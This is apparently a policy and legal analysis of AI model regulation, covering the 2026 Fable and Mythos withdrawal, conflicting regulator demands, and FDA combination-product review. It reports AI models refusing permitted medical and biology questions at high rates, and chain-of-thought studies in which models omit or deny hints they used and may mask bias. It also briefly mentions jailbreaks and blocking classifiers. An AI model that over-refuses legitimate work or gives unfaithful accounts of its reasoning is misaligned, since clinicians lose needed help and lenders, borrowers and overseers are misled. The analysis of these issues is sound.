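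US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and both they and Anthropic knew that narrow jailbreaks were possible. But they had not agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal, and more testing would not have solved that problem. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

The legal basis was also uncertain, and the government had not published its reasoning. Export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without making a public rule. Rozenshtein considers this the most likely route and calls it plausible. It was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

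Customers never receive the model. They send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, and export law has not traditionally covered this kind of remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreign remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, neither export law nor sanctions law squarely supports the order.

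On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of US organisations use Mythos again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. According to DW, the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

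### Whether this amounts to licensing

Other developers seem to have adjusted quickly. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together work as a licensing system, even if no single step creates one. A developer that has seen the government force a competitor's product off the market is unlikely to treat a request as optional. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the R Street Institute, whose politics are very different, also describes the June directive as the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed.

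The label is open to dispute. No rule obliges a developer to get approval, and Anthropic launched Fable without it. OpenAI agreed to a request. The directive applied to two models for less than three weeks. It also formally restricted only foreigners' access, so a developer that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans.

The critics are right about the practical effect on a company planning a release, but as an evidence standard the arrangement is much less developed than a licence. An applicant for a drug licence knows what the FDA must find, roughly what evidence is enough and how to challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October,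 Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether developers can share models with other governments.

Many of the critics accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models under a clear and fair statutory process, and Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards. They mainly object to a power that has no published test and no obvious protection against favouritism. The worry about favouritism had some basis, because the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic when it acted.

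### Effects on hospitals, banks and other users

No hospital or bank appears to have reported a failed service or an injured patient because of the withdrawal. The damage was probably small because, according to Forrester's *Total Recall*, many organisations were testing Fable but most had not yet built it into their products. Forrester warns that they might have done so by the time of a later suspension, and that depending on a single frontier model is now a risk to continuity.

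The clearest complaints came from about 100 security specialists, who called for the government to reverse the order because it took tools away from defenders (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They offered a judgement, not a count of attacks that the models would have prevented. CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning that European hospitals, energy providers and banks could suffer, but it doesn't identify any that did. JPMorgan took Claude off its approved list for staff in Hong Kong, according to The Next Web's *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*, but nothing shows that the directive caused this.

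The June order had directed officials to help rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are the least able to switch models at short notice. If Alder suddenly became unavailable, the clinical app's maker could stop the service or move to another model it had never tested with patients.

### Why a safe base model can still be a poor product

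Capability tests are designed to find the best a model can do for a skilled, persistent user. A clinic or a bank needs to know how the model usually performs for ordinary people, and how badly it can fail. If Alder solves a difficult hacking problem once in 100 attempts, a security evaluator should worry, but a bank couldn't use Alder if it read payslips correctly at that same rate.

The size of the harm also differs. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An app that gives wrong doses may harm patients one at a time, and no single case would come near either threshold. A loan agent could treat thousands of applicants unfairly without causing an incident reportable under the Act.

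Safeguards can make a deployed system perform worse. A classifier meant to block requests about biological weapons might also block a doctor's legitimate question about an infection. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A medical product built on Fable could therefore answer some questions with a model that the product's maker had not tested, so the maker would need to include those cases in its trials.

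## Where the proofs conflict when the model is the same

The regulators in the Alder example want different evidence about products that share one model. The table compares their demands using the five questions that describe an evidence standard. The three product columns cover US law, and the last column covers the duties of Alder's developer under the EU AI Act and its code of practice, assuming that Alder poses systemic risk.

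| | Clinical app (FDA) | Loan agent (bank examiners and lending law) | Driving software (NHTSA) | Alder itself (EU AI Office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the regulator assess?** | The finished device | The bank's controls, and its reasons for each refusal | The vehicle | The base model and its safeguards |
| **Who must prove the case?** | The app firm | The bank, including staff independent of the developers | The carmaker certifies; NHTSA has to show any defect | Alder's developer, usually with outside evaluators |
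| **When?** | Before sale, if the app needs review | Throughout use; normally within 30 days for a credit decision | At sale, then after crashes or suspected defects | By the time Alder goes on the market, and afterwards |
| **To what certainty?** | Reasonable assurance, or equivalence to an older device | Examiners' judgement, with no pass mark; the reasons must be the real ones | A pass in fixed tests, none of which covers driving decisions | A reasoned case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
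| **What happens after a change?** | New review if safety could change significantly, unless a change control plan covers it | The bank decides what to retest | No approval; a recall if the change causes a safety defect | The developer reassesses the risk |

Demands count as incompatible only if a firm has no lawful way to meet both, whatever the cost.

### A safety patch to the shared model

Suppose attackers find a way to make Alder write working malware, and the developer retrains the model to prevent it. The developer has good reason to replace the old version everywhere at once. But the app firm's clinical results and the bank's validation are for the old version, and neither firm can assume they hold for the new one.

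Some model updates change behaviour very little, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design requests to 19 models, five times each. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or protein from an organism under the strictest controls. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 percent of the harmless requests, up from 33.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the stricter behaviour gained nothing there. A laboratory that had no trouble with the first update would have had no reason to expect this change from the second.

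A small model update can matter too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often newer models lost an ability their predecessors had when grading search results. With one prompt, the rate was 2.3 percent for the move from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, but another prompt produced much higher rates in nearly all model families. If the loan agent had the same 2.3 percent rate, it would newly mishandle about 230 of every 10,000 files, even if its overall accuracy had improved. The bank would also struggle to find those files without retesting everything, because *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no warning sign that works in general.

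Sometimes an update breaks a product because of one of the product's own settings. In a small comparison reported in *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-4o returned an answer to all 22 clinical questions. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for seven of them when the user appeared to be a doctor, although it answered when the user appeared to be a layperson. Every empty response had used the full output limit. An app firm that kept its old limit after the update could have started showing doctors blank screens. The researchers considered the comparison too small to show a trend.

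The app firm could ask the developer to keep the old version running. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends specifying a locked version for evaluations, but a locked version can still give different answers to the same prompt. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test of 14 commercial deployments on 70 prompts about device documents, with repeated runs on the same day. No deployment gave identical output for every prompt, and 12 of the 14 changed at least one label between runs. When one prompt asked whether a study of glucose meters had used enough meters and measurements, two runs gave opposite answers and the other three were inconclusive. The test did not measure how often the labels were wrong.

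Customers also have trouble confirming that a frozen version has stayed frozen. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs of a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 that had disappeared from all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that the provider must have silently updated the model. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected a hidden change there too, but a single failure could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

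The developer can often avoid the conflict by putting the patch in a separate classifier and leaving the model alone, or by keeping the old version available to a few trusted customers while they retest. If the old version is too dangerous to run for anyone, the app firm can still comply with every rule by suspending its service, though this could harm patients who depend on the app. The demands would be strictly incompatible only if one authority forbade the change or the suspension while another ordered the old version off the market.

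### A thousand cases without a failure

Suppose a laboratory tests Alder on 1,000 cases and finds no failures. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. This result is good evidence for some claims but almost useless for others.

| Claim | Failure rate it requires | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The loan agent misreads fewer than 1 in 100 payslips | Below 1% | Yes, if the cases were payslips like the bank's |
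| The app misses fewer than 1 in 200 emergencies | Below 0.5% | Yes, if all 1,000 cases were emergencies; if only 50 were, the bound for emergencies is about 6% |
| The app gives a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 answers | Below 0.01% | No; this needs about 30,000 cases without a failure |
| The car has a lower death rate than human drivers | Below about 1 per 100 million miles | No; this needs about 275 million miles without a death |
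| No attacker can get past Alder's safeguards | Zero | No; attackers look for methods that the test left out |

If the laboratory ran the same 1,000 cases ten times, it would learn how consistent Alder is on those cases. It would still have only 1,000 distinct cases, and it would learn nothing about patients or payslips that they do not represent.

A model can also score well on average while failing the cases that matter most to one regulator. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o and its smaller version judged drug recommendations for 500 invented lung cancer patients. In 60 cases the drug suited the tumour, but a specialist needed to review the plan first, for example because the patient was very frail. With a detailed checklist in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 90.1 out of 100 for overall safety, yet it labelled none of the 60 cases correctly. It approved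 31 outright and called the other 29 unsupported. The researchers' own rule-based program scored 92.4 overall and labelled 56 of the 60 correctly.

The comparison favours the program because the same team designed both the program and the cases, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Still, the overall scores, which were barely two points apart, did not show that the model had failed completely on one group of patients. The researchers call this "over-refusal", although the model never declined to answer.

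Alder's developer and customers could meet all of these demands by running separate tests. The bank would sample ordinary files, the app firm would test many emergencies and frail patients, and security evaluators would attack the safeguards. The demands could conflict directly if training that removed a rare, dangerous failure made Alder noticeably worse at routine work. Even then, the developer could supply two versions, though it would have to maintain and test both.

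### Accurate decisions and true reasons

A bank has to give its real reasons for refusing credit. Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a bank might hope to take its reasons from that text. This would work only if the text were *faithful*, meaning that it reflected what produced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to an exam question, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work, including a study at Anthropic in which Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The review adds that reasoning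 tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But other researchers found that a model may keep writing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

The reasoning can mislead as well as leave things out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models denied seeing a hint they had plainly used. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that irrelevant features of a question can have the same effect. Models sometimes changed their answers when researchers only reordered the options, then gave logical-sounding reasons for the new answer. If the loan agent refused more applicants when the bank statement came before the payslip in the file, it would probably explain those refusals by pointing to income or debt.

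These experiments show that a bank needs independent evidence before it relies on the agent's account of itself. They do not give an error rate for lending, because exam questions with planted hints are unlike loan files. *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes evidence that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) partly defends the models, arguing that an explanation compresses a complicated process, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. A sensible standard might be whether an observer who reads the explanation can predict the model's answer. This helps a lender up to a point, because Regulation B requires only the principal reasons. But in the hint tests, the omitted factor changed the answer, so it is hard to dismiss as minor. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026)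 raises the more worrying possibility that plausible legal reasoning could mask biases from a model's training data. For example, a refusal might cite a short job history when the real influence was the applicant's neighbourhood.

The same explanation could be acceptable in medicine, where the exclusion from device law depends partly on whether a professional can check the basis of a recommendation. A doctor who reads the guideline that Alder cites can judge whether the advice is sound, even if the guideline had little effect on how Alder produced it. A refused borrower has no equivalent check. Low income may be a good reason to refuse a loan without being the reason the bank refused this one. An explanation that helps a doctor could therefore put a lender in breach of the law.

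The bank can still meet its duty, because no rule obliges it to use the most accurate model available. If it leaves the decision to a scorecard, it may refuse some people who would have repaid, or lend to more people who will not. Those errors matter, but they result from a choice between two designs, not from contradictory orders by two regulators.

### Strict safeguards and medical questions

A model that refuses to explain how a toxin acts on the body may reassure a security evaluator but be useless to a toxicologist. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions, scored the responses against fixed answers and counted refusals separately.

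Fable refused 17.4 percent of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4 percent of 1,122 cases on a test of rare disease diagnosis. The other models refused at most 0.4 percent on any of the text benchmarks. When Fable did answer the exam questions, it was right 96.6 percent of the time, slightly better than the others. All three other models correctly answered 83 percent of the exam questions Fable refused, so difficulty alone does not explain the refusals. Most of the refused exam questions were about basic science, such as how a disease works, rather than patient care.

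Anthropic had intended much of this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it while researchers refined the safeguards. An update on 7 August cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. The study of Fable's refusals predates that update, so its figures probably overstate how often the model would refuse a clinician now. Anthropic continued to block dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left the model unsuitable for professional biology and drug development.

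The effect of a block on a medical product depends on how the product's maker has set it up. Anthropic designed Fable to pass blocked requests to a less capable model, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in any of their 1,945 refusals, probably because they used the API, the interface through which other firms' software reaches the model. In the documentation for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a later version, Anthropic tells API customers that they have to configure the fallback themselves. If a firm overlooked this, a patient could be left with no answer.

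Other models refuse far less. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These results show that a capable model can answer medical questions with few refusals, but not that it would also refuse to help someone plan an attack.

*RefusalBench* measures how often models refuse harmless and dangerous requests in protein design. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0 percent of the harmless requests and 81.7 percent of those in the most dangerous group. All four Claude models refused everything in the most dangerous group, but each also refused at least 32 percent of the harmless requests. No model in the study refused every request in the most dangerous group while refusing few harmless ones. However, even the most dangerous requests had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them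 isn't necessarily the right target. xAI and Anthropic appear to have set different thresholds for refusal, and a regulator that looked only at dangerous requests would miss how much refusals hinder ordinary research.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. As before, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable is the version open to all users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through programmes that verify their identity.

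Anthropic has published some evidence of how much the safeguards affect performance. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference suggests the safeguards rarely interfere with general scientific work. For designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic gives only a Mythos score, 85.1 percent, so the published figures don't show how much performance Fable's users lose in the work where the safeguards matter most.

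For a drug company, this arrangement largely resolves the conflict between safety and usefulness. The public gets a version with strict limits, while the company can apply for one that will discuss its research, so evidence about misuse has to cover the safeguards and the checks on customers as well as the model. If the checks are weak, tests of Fable's refusals provide little evidence about the risk from Mythos.

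An app for patients is harder to accommodate. The developer can verify the firm that makes the app, but the firm may have a million users and know almost nothing about most of them. An attacker could pose as a patient if the app used a model with relaxed safeguards, but with the strict version, some patients with legitimate questions would get an answer from a weaker model or no answer. The firm could limit the app to a narrow range of medical tasks and add its own filters. It would then have to test whether those filters missed attacks or blocked legitimate questions.

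Monitoring for misuse can also conflict with confidentiality. By default, Anthropic keeps data from both products for 30 days for safety monitoring, but a hospital or bank might have promised that no supplier would store its records. Anthropic lets some eligible customers opt out of storage for now, and is preparing a system that would monitor records kept on the customer's own infrastructure. If that system works, Anthropic can monitor for misuse and the customer can keep its promise, though the customer will have another control to run and explain to its regulator.

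### How much of this is only duplicated work

A sceptic could reply that regulators seldom disagree about the same thing. The FDA judges the app and a bank examiner judges the loan agent. If the FDA rejects the app while the bank passes its examination, the agencies have not contradicted each other, because the products share only the model. On this view, the firms' main problem is repeated paperwork.

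There is good evidence that deployed systems differ. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of refusals by Claude models carried the same classification, "safety policy", and they attributed the results to Anthropic's whole service, not just the trained model. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) put 50 patient questions to GPT-5.3 through ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API, because the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model can differ between them. Fable and Mythos show that a developer can deliberately give different users different products from one model. In all four conflicts, a firm with enough money and a cooperative developer has some lawful way to comply.

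But much of the extra work isn't duplicated, because each regulator's question needs its own tests. The sceptic's argument is weakest when Alder changes. The app firm and the bank can add their own prompts and filters, but they can't keep using a version after the developer retires it. Each has to repeat its tests on a schedule set by a company that neither regulator may directly oversee. A large bank might negotiate more time, but a small app firm may have to either use an untested model or suspend its service.

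There appear to be no public cases of two regulators making incompatible demands of a firm about the same base model. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 comes closest, since one agency's decision removed a model from customers in every sector, but no health or banking regulator is known to have ordered anyone to keep using it. The medical refusals are a measured drawback of safeguards, but no second regulator had demanded that Fable answer.

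This absence of public cases is only weak evidence that such conflicts will stay rare. Few medical products that depend on a general-purpose model have gone through full FDA review, and banks have only recently begun to use AI agents. Bank examinations are confidential, as are most contracts between developers and their customers. A firm that quietly dropped a product because it couldn't retest in time would probably leave no public record of the conflict.

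## How the United States reviews products that are both drug and device

A prefilled inhaler contains a drug and a device that delivers it. If the drug and the device went through separate reviews, two parts of the FDA could ask the maker for overlapping studies or reach different conclusions about the same inhaler. To prevent this, the agency puts one of its centres in charge of the review and has the others advise it.

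US law calls the inhaler a *combination product*, which means a product that combines at least two of three types: drugs, devices and biological products (such as vaccines or antibodies). The parts may form a single object or come in one package, like a first-aid kit with bandages and antibiotic ointment. A company can also sell them separately with labels that specify their use together. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Combination Products* gives the example of a light-sensitive drug and the laser that activates it. Two drugs in one tablet don't count, and neither does a general-purpose syringe.

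### Choosing the lead centre

Three FDA centres review medical products for people: one for drugs, one for devices and one for biological products. Since 1990 the law has required the agency to give one centre the main responsibility for each combination product, based on the product's *primary mode of action*. Congress didn't define that term at first, and the FDA relied on precedents and on 1991 agreements between the centres. The agency adopted a formal definition in *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (Federal Register, 2005).

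Under the 2005 rule, a *mode of action* is the means by which a product achieves its intended therapeutic effect. "Therapeutic" here also covers diagnosis and prevention. The *primary* mode of action is the one that the FDA expects to contribute most to the product's overall intended effect. To identify it, the agency looks at what the product is for, what each part is supposed to do and how long each part contributes.

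One of the FDA's examples is a stent that slowly releases a drug. The stent holds a narrowed artery open, which is a device action. The drug stops new tissue from growing and blocking the artery again, which is a drug action. The drug mainly improves the results of a stent that would work without it, so the FDA considers the physical support more important and its device centre leads the review.

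A surgeon might also implant a disc that releases chemotherapy where a tumour used to be. The disc is a device too, but the drug it delivers is what keeps the tumour from coming back, so the drug centre leads the review.

This test depends on which part provides most of the benefit, not on which part is more dangerous. The stent would stay with the device centre even if its coating were new and poorly understood, as long as the main benefit still came from holding the artery open. The device centre would then have to get advice about the coating.

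### Products with two independent actions

Sometimes neither action is clearly the main one. The FDA then applies two fallback steps in order:

1. If a centre already regulates combination products that raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness as a whole, that centre leads.
2. If there is no such centre, the lead goes to the one with the most expertise in the most significant safety and effectiveness questions that the product raises.

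The FDA illustrates these steps with a contact lens that corrects vision and releases a drug for glaucoma, an eye disease. The two actions treat different conditions and neither supports the other, so the agency can't name a primary one. No company has submitted a similar combination before, so the agency can't assign the product at the first step. At the second step, it decides that the hardest questions concern how the drug is made and how well it works in patients, while the lens is fairly routine. The drug centre also has experience with other drugs delivered by contact lens, so it leads the review.

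If another company later submits an essentially identical lens, the drug centre gets it at the first step, because that centre already regulates a similar product. An early decision about an unusual product can therefore determine which centre reviews similar products later. This makes the system more predictable, but a poor early decision could last a long time.

The assignment also depends on the intended use. If a company offers one product for two uses, and a different action matters most for each, the FDA may assign the two uses to different centres.

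### Requesting a designation

When the right centre is obvious, a company applies to it. Otherwise, the company can send a *request for designation* to the Office of Combination Products, which Congress created in 2002. According to the FDA's *RFD Process*, a company can also use this procedure for an ordinary drug or device whose classification is unclear or in dispute.

The company has 15 pages to describe the product, identify its primary mode of action and recommend a centre. The Office takes up to five working days to check that the request is complete, and then has 60 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the company's recommendation takes effect. The FDA can change a designation only with the company's consent or for public health reasons based on scientific evidence.

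Companies can also ask for informal advice through a *pre-request*, which has no page limit and allows more discussion. The advice isn't binding, and the FDA's 60-day limit for giving it is only a goal. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), an independent study that the FDA commissioned, examined 46 pre-requests and only three formal requests from a 17-month period. The FDA had to ask for more information in 57 percent of the pre-requests. In some cases the company had been reluctant to provide facts that might count against assignment to the centre it wanted.

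The Office reports its results to Congress every year. These figures come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2023 and the one for fiscal year 2024, which ended in September 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal requests received | 66 | 48 |
| Requests too incomplete to review | 54 | 34 |
| Decisions issued | 8 | 11 |
| Decisions within 60 days | 8 | 11 |
| New applications for combination products | 735 | 645 |
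| Consultations between centres | 1,199 | 1,162 |

The Office met every deadline, but the clock starts only once a request is complete, and most requests never reached that point. The Office also used nearly all the time it had, taking 59 days on average in 2024, with a median of 60. Some decisions might well have taken longer without the rule that gives the company the choice on day 61. The Office also answered 39 pre-requests that year, 74 percent of them within 60 days of receiving enough information.

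Designation requests are rare compared with applications, so in most cases companies and centres seem to agree on the lead centre without a formal decision. Of the 11 decisions in 2024, six were about products that turned out not to be combinations.

### Who decides what

The lead centre reviews the product, decides whether it can go on sale and oversees it afterwards. One application is usually enough, and since 2016 the law has required the FDA to use just one whenever appropriate. The type of application normally depends on the product's primary mode of action. The maker of the drug-releasing disc would file a new drug application, and the maker of the stent would use one of the device routes. The FDA sometimes allows or requires separate applications for the parts.

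A consulting centre gives the lead centre a written review of the part of the product it knows best. If the drug centre is reviewing a prefilled injector, it might ask the device centre whether the mechanism reliably delivers the full dose. For the stent, the device centre might ask the drug centre about the chemistry and toxicity of the coating. In 2024 the drug centre sent 704 such requests to the device centre, and the device centre sent 346 to the drug centre. Together, these were about 90 percent of all consultations.

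The Office of Combination Products classifies products and assigns them to centres when there is doubt, monitors consultations, and tries to keep the centres' advice consistent. It does not review applications or decide whether a product is safe and effective. It can settle a formal dispute about a slow review, although no company filed one in 2024. A company that disagrees with the outcome of a review has to appeal through the lead centre.

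The choice of lead centre usually determines the evidence standard in practice, though not formally. The FDA stated in 2005 that a product's primary mode of action determines only which centre leads the review, and that the agency decides separately how many applications the product needs and of what kind. But the primary mode of action usually determines the type of application too, so a company whose product is assigned to the device centre will normally have to meet the device standard for the whole product.

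### Merging the factory and reporting rules

The duties that come with each part of a product still apply after a lead centre is chosen. A prefilled syringe is partly a drug and partly a device, and the FDA has separate manufacturing rules for each. A company that followed both in full would need two largely overlapping sets of procedures for tasks such as training staff, keeping records and investigating faults.

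A 2013 FDA rule, now in Part 4 of the agency's regulations, lets a factory that makes a combination product choose how to comply with the drug and device manufacturing rules. It can either follow both sets in full or follow one and add only listed requirements from the other.

| Main rules the factory follows | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing rules | Device requirements on management responsibility, design, purchasing and correcting the causes of faults, plus installation and servicing where relevant |
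| Device quality rules | Drug requirements on testing ingredients and containers, checking yields, tamper-evident packaging, expiry dates, testing before release, stability, special tests and reserve samples |

A drug company that starts making prefilled syringes can therefore keep its existing system, but it has to add requirements such as *design controls*. This means writing down what the syringe must do and testing that the design does it. A stent maker that adds a drug coating keeps its device system but must now show, for example, how long the drug stays stable. The lists of added requirements are short because the FDA included only those that the other set of rules did not adequately cover. The FDA also has to keep the lists up to date, and it had to adjust Part 4 when it moved its device quality rules to an international standard in February 2026.

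A second rule, issued in December 2016, did the same for reports of harm. A company follows the reporting rules for the type of application it holds and adds certain reports for the other part. For example, a company that sells an injector under a drug approval must report a serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days, as any drug company must. It must also report some device malfunctions, usually within 30 days, even if nobody was hurt. If one event triggers several reporting duties, a single report can satisfy them all, provided it contains the required information and meets the earliest deadline.

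Two companies may hold separate approvals for the parts of one combination product. If either learns of a death, a serious injury or another reportable side effect linked to the product, it must tell the other within five days. Without this rule, the drug company might know about an overdose while the device company knew only about a sticking valve.

The change took years to complete. The FDA put off enforcing parts of the reporting rule until July 2020 and others until 2021, according to its report to Congress for fiscal year 2019.

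### Complaints about consultations

Companies have complained more about what happens after the lead centre is chosen than about the choice itself. In 2014 an industry group, the Combination Products Coalition, gave the FDA a survey in which companies said the centres did not coordinate or communicate well, causing confusion and delay. New applications had been fairly steady since 2007, but consultations had risen sharply.

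The FDA's planning office investigated through four focus groups with reviewers and 18 interviews with other staff. The resulting report, the FDA's *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (2015), identified four main problems:

- The centres had different timetables, data requirements and ways of managing a review.
- Reviewers could not quickly get into another centre's databases.
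- Staff were often unsure whom to ask, and many requests for advice were incomplete or vague.
- Lead centres did not pay for the time of the staff they consulted, who sometimes gave this work lower priority than the reviews their own centre charged fees for.

The planners recommended clearer guidance, easier access to databases, an updated procedure and request form, a contact directory, and a way to measure how long consultations take. They also noted that most groups were still meeting the deadlines they received.

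In 2016 the FDA set timelines for each step of a consultation, defined who was responsible for what, standardised the request form and trained staff. It also created the Combination Products Policy Council to decide difficult questions involving several centres. The FDA's *FY 2016 Performance Report to Congress for the Office of Combination Products* lists the pre-request among that year's changes. The agency tested parts of the new process in a pilot and hoped to use it in all its offices by mid-2017, according to RAPS's *FDA Begins Intercenter Pilot Project on Combination Products*. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 made the Office of Combination Products responsible for keeping the centres' reviews aligned.

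### Whether the delays fell

The best figures on lateness come from Eastern Research Group's study, which covered September 2018 to January 2020. The researchers examined 86 requests that the drug centre sent to the device centre, for 34 products.

| Step | Share on time |
|---|---|
| Drug centre sends the request within the recommended period | 56% |
| Device centre assigns a reviewer within the recommended period | 38% |
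| Device centre finishes by the date the drug centre requested | 34% |

The causes were already known from 2015. Some requests went to the wrong group or lacked information, and device reviewers had trouble opening the drug centre's files. A new computer system introduced during the study was meant to help, but staff found it hard to use.

The last figure probably overstates the problem. Reviewers sometimes emailed their advice before formally submitting it, and some of the requested deadlines were unreasonably short. The researchers concluded that the process was fundamentally sound. But companies noticed some of the delays, and told the researchers that the device centre's comments sometimes arrived close to or after an important meeting or the end of the 30-day safety check before a first human trial.

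There is no good evidence that the 2016 reforms made consultations faster. The FDA does not appear to have published a comparable figure for earlier years. The 2015 statement that most groups met their deadlines came from interviews, while the 34 percent came from computer records, so comparing them can't show a decline either. The number of consultations stayed between about 1,150 and 1,200 a year from 2020 to 2024, but these counts don't measure how long each consultation took.

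The final decision can still be on time when advice is late. Among applications for combination products received in fiscal year 2023, the FDA met its time goal for 96 percent of standard new drug applications and all 38 device submissions on the 510(k) route. It met the goal for 82 percent of priority drug applications, though there were only 11 of them. These figures cover different years from the consultation study, but they suggest that the lead centre's reviewers often make up for the delay by doing their own work faster.

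The system also depends on a small group of experienced people. According to RAPS, the Office's director, James Bertram, told a conference that a number of staff had left over the past year but that the Office had generally met its obligations.

### Prevor's skin wash

Before the FDA can choose a lead center, it has to decide whether each part is a drug or a device. Nearly every medical device also fits the broad legal definition of a drug, so the distinction depends on an exclusion in the device definition, which says that a product is not a device if it achieves its primary intended purposes through chemical action in or on the body. Companies have gone to court over the meaning of this exclusion because the classification can change what they have to prove.

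In 2009 the French company Prevor asked the FDA to classify its Diphoterine Skin Wash as a device. Workers spray it on their skin after a splash of acid or another corrosive chemical. Prevor had sold the product abroad as a device since 1996. It said that about 90 percent of the effect came from physically washing the chemical away and about 10 percent from neutralising it. The FDA decided that the liquid was a drug because it worked "at least in part" through chemical action. Since the canister was a device, the agency classified the liquid and canister together as a combination product and assigned it to the drug centre.

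Judge Rosemary Collyer (2012), in *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, overturned that decision. She found that the words "at least in part" widened the exclusion so much that even a trivial chemical effect could stop a product from being a device. The FDA had also treated a similar product differently, letting its device centre lead the review of a lotion that removes chemicals from the skin because the sponge that applies it also scrubs. Collyer thought this distinction was flimsy, since the force of Prevor's spray also helps to remove chemicals. She sent the case back to the agency without ruling that the skin wash was a device.

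In 2013 the FDA reached the same result with a new test, under which a liquid was a drug if chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to its purpose. Collyer rejected that test in 2014 because the statute requires chemical action to *achieve* the purpose, but this time she accepted the agency's reasons for treating the lotion differently.

The FDA's *Diphoterine® Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (2015) assigned the product to the drug centre for a third time. The agency now argued that if the product prevented burns at all, it must do so mainly by neutralising the chemical. Under published standards, a portable emergency shower must deliver at least 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons. Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon, so washing alone was unlikely to explain any protection against burns.

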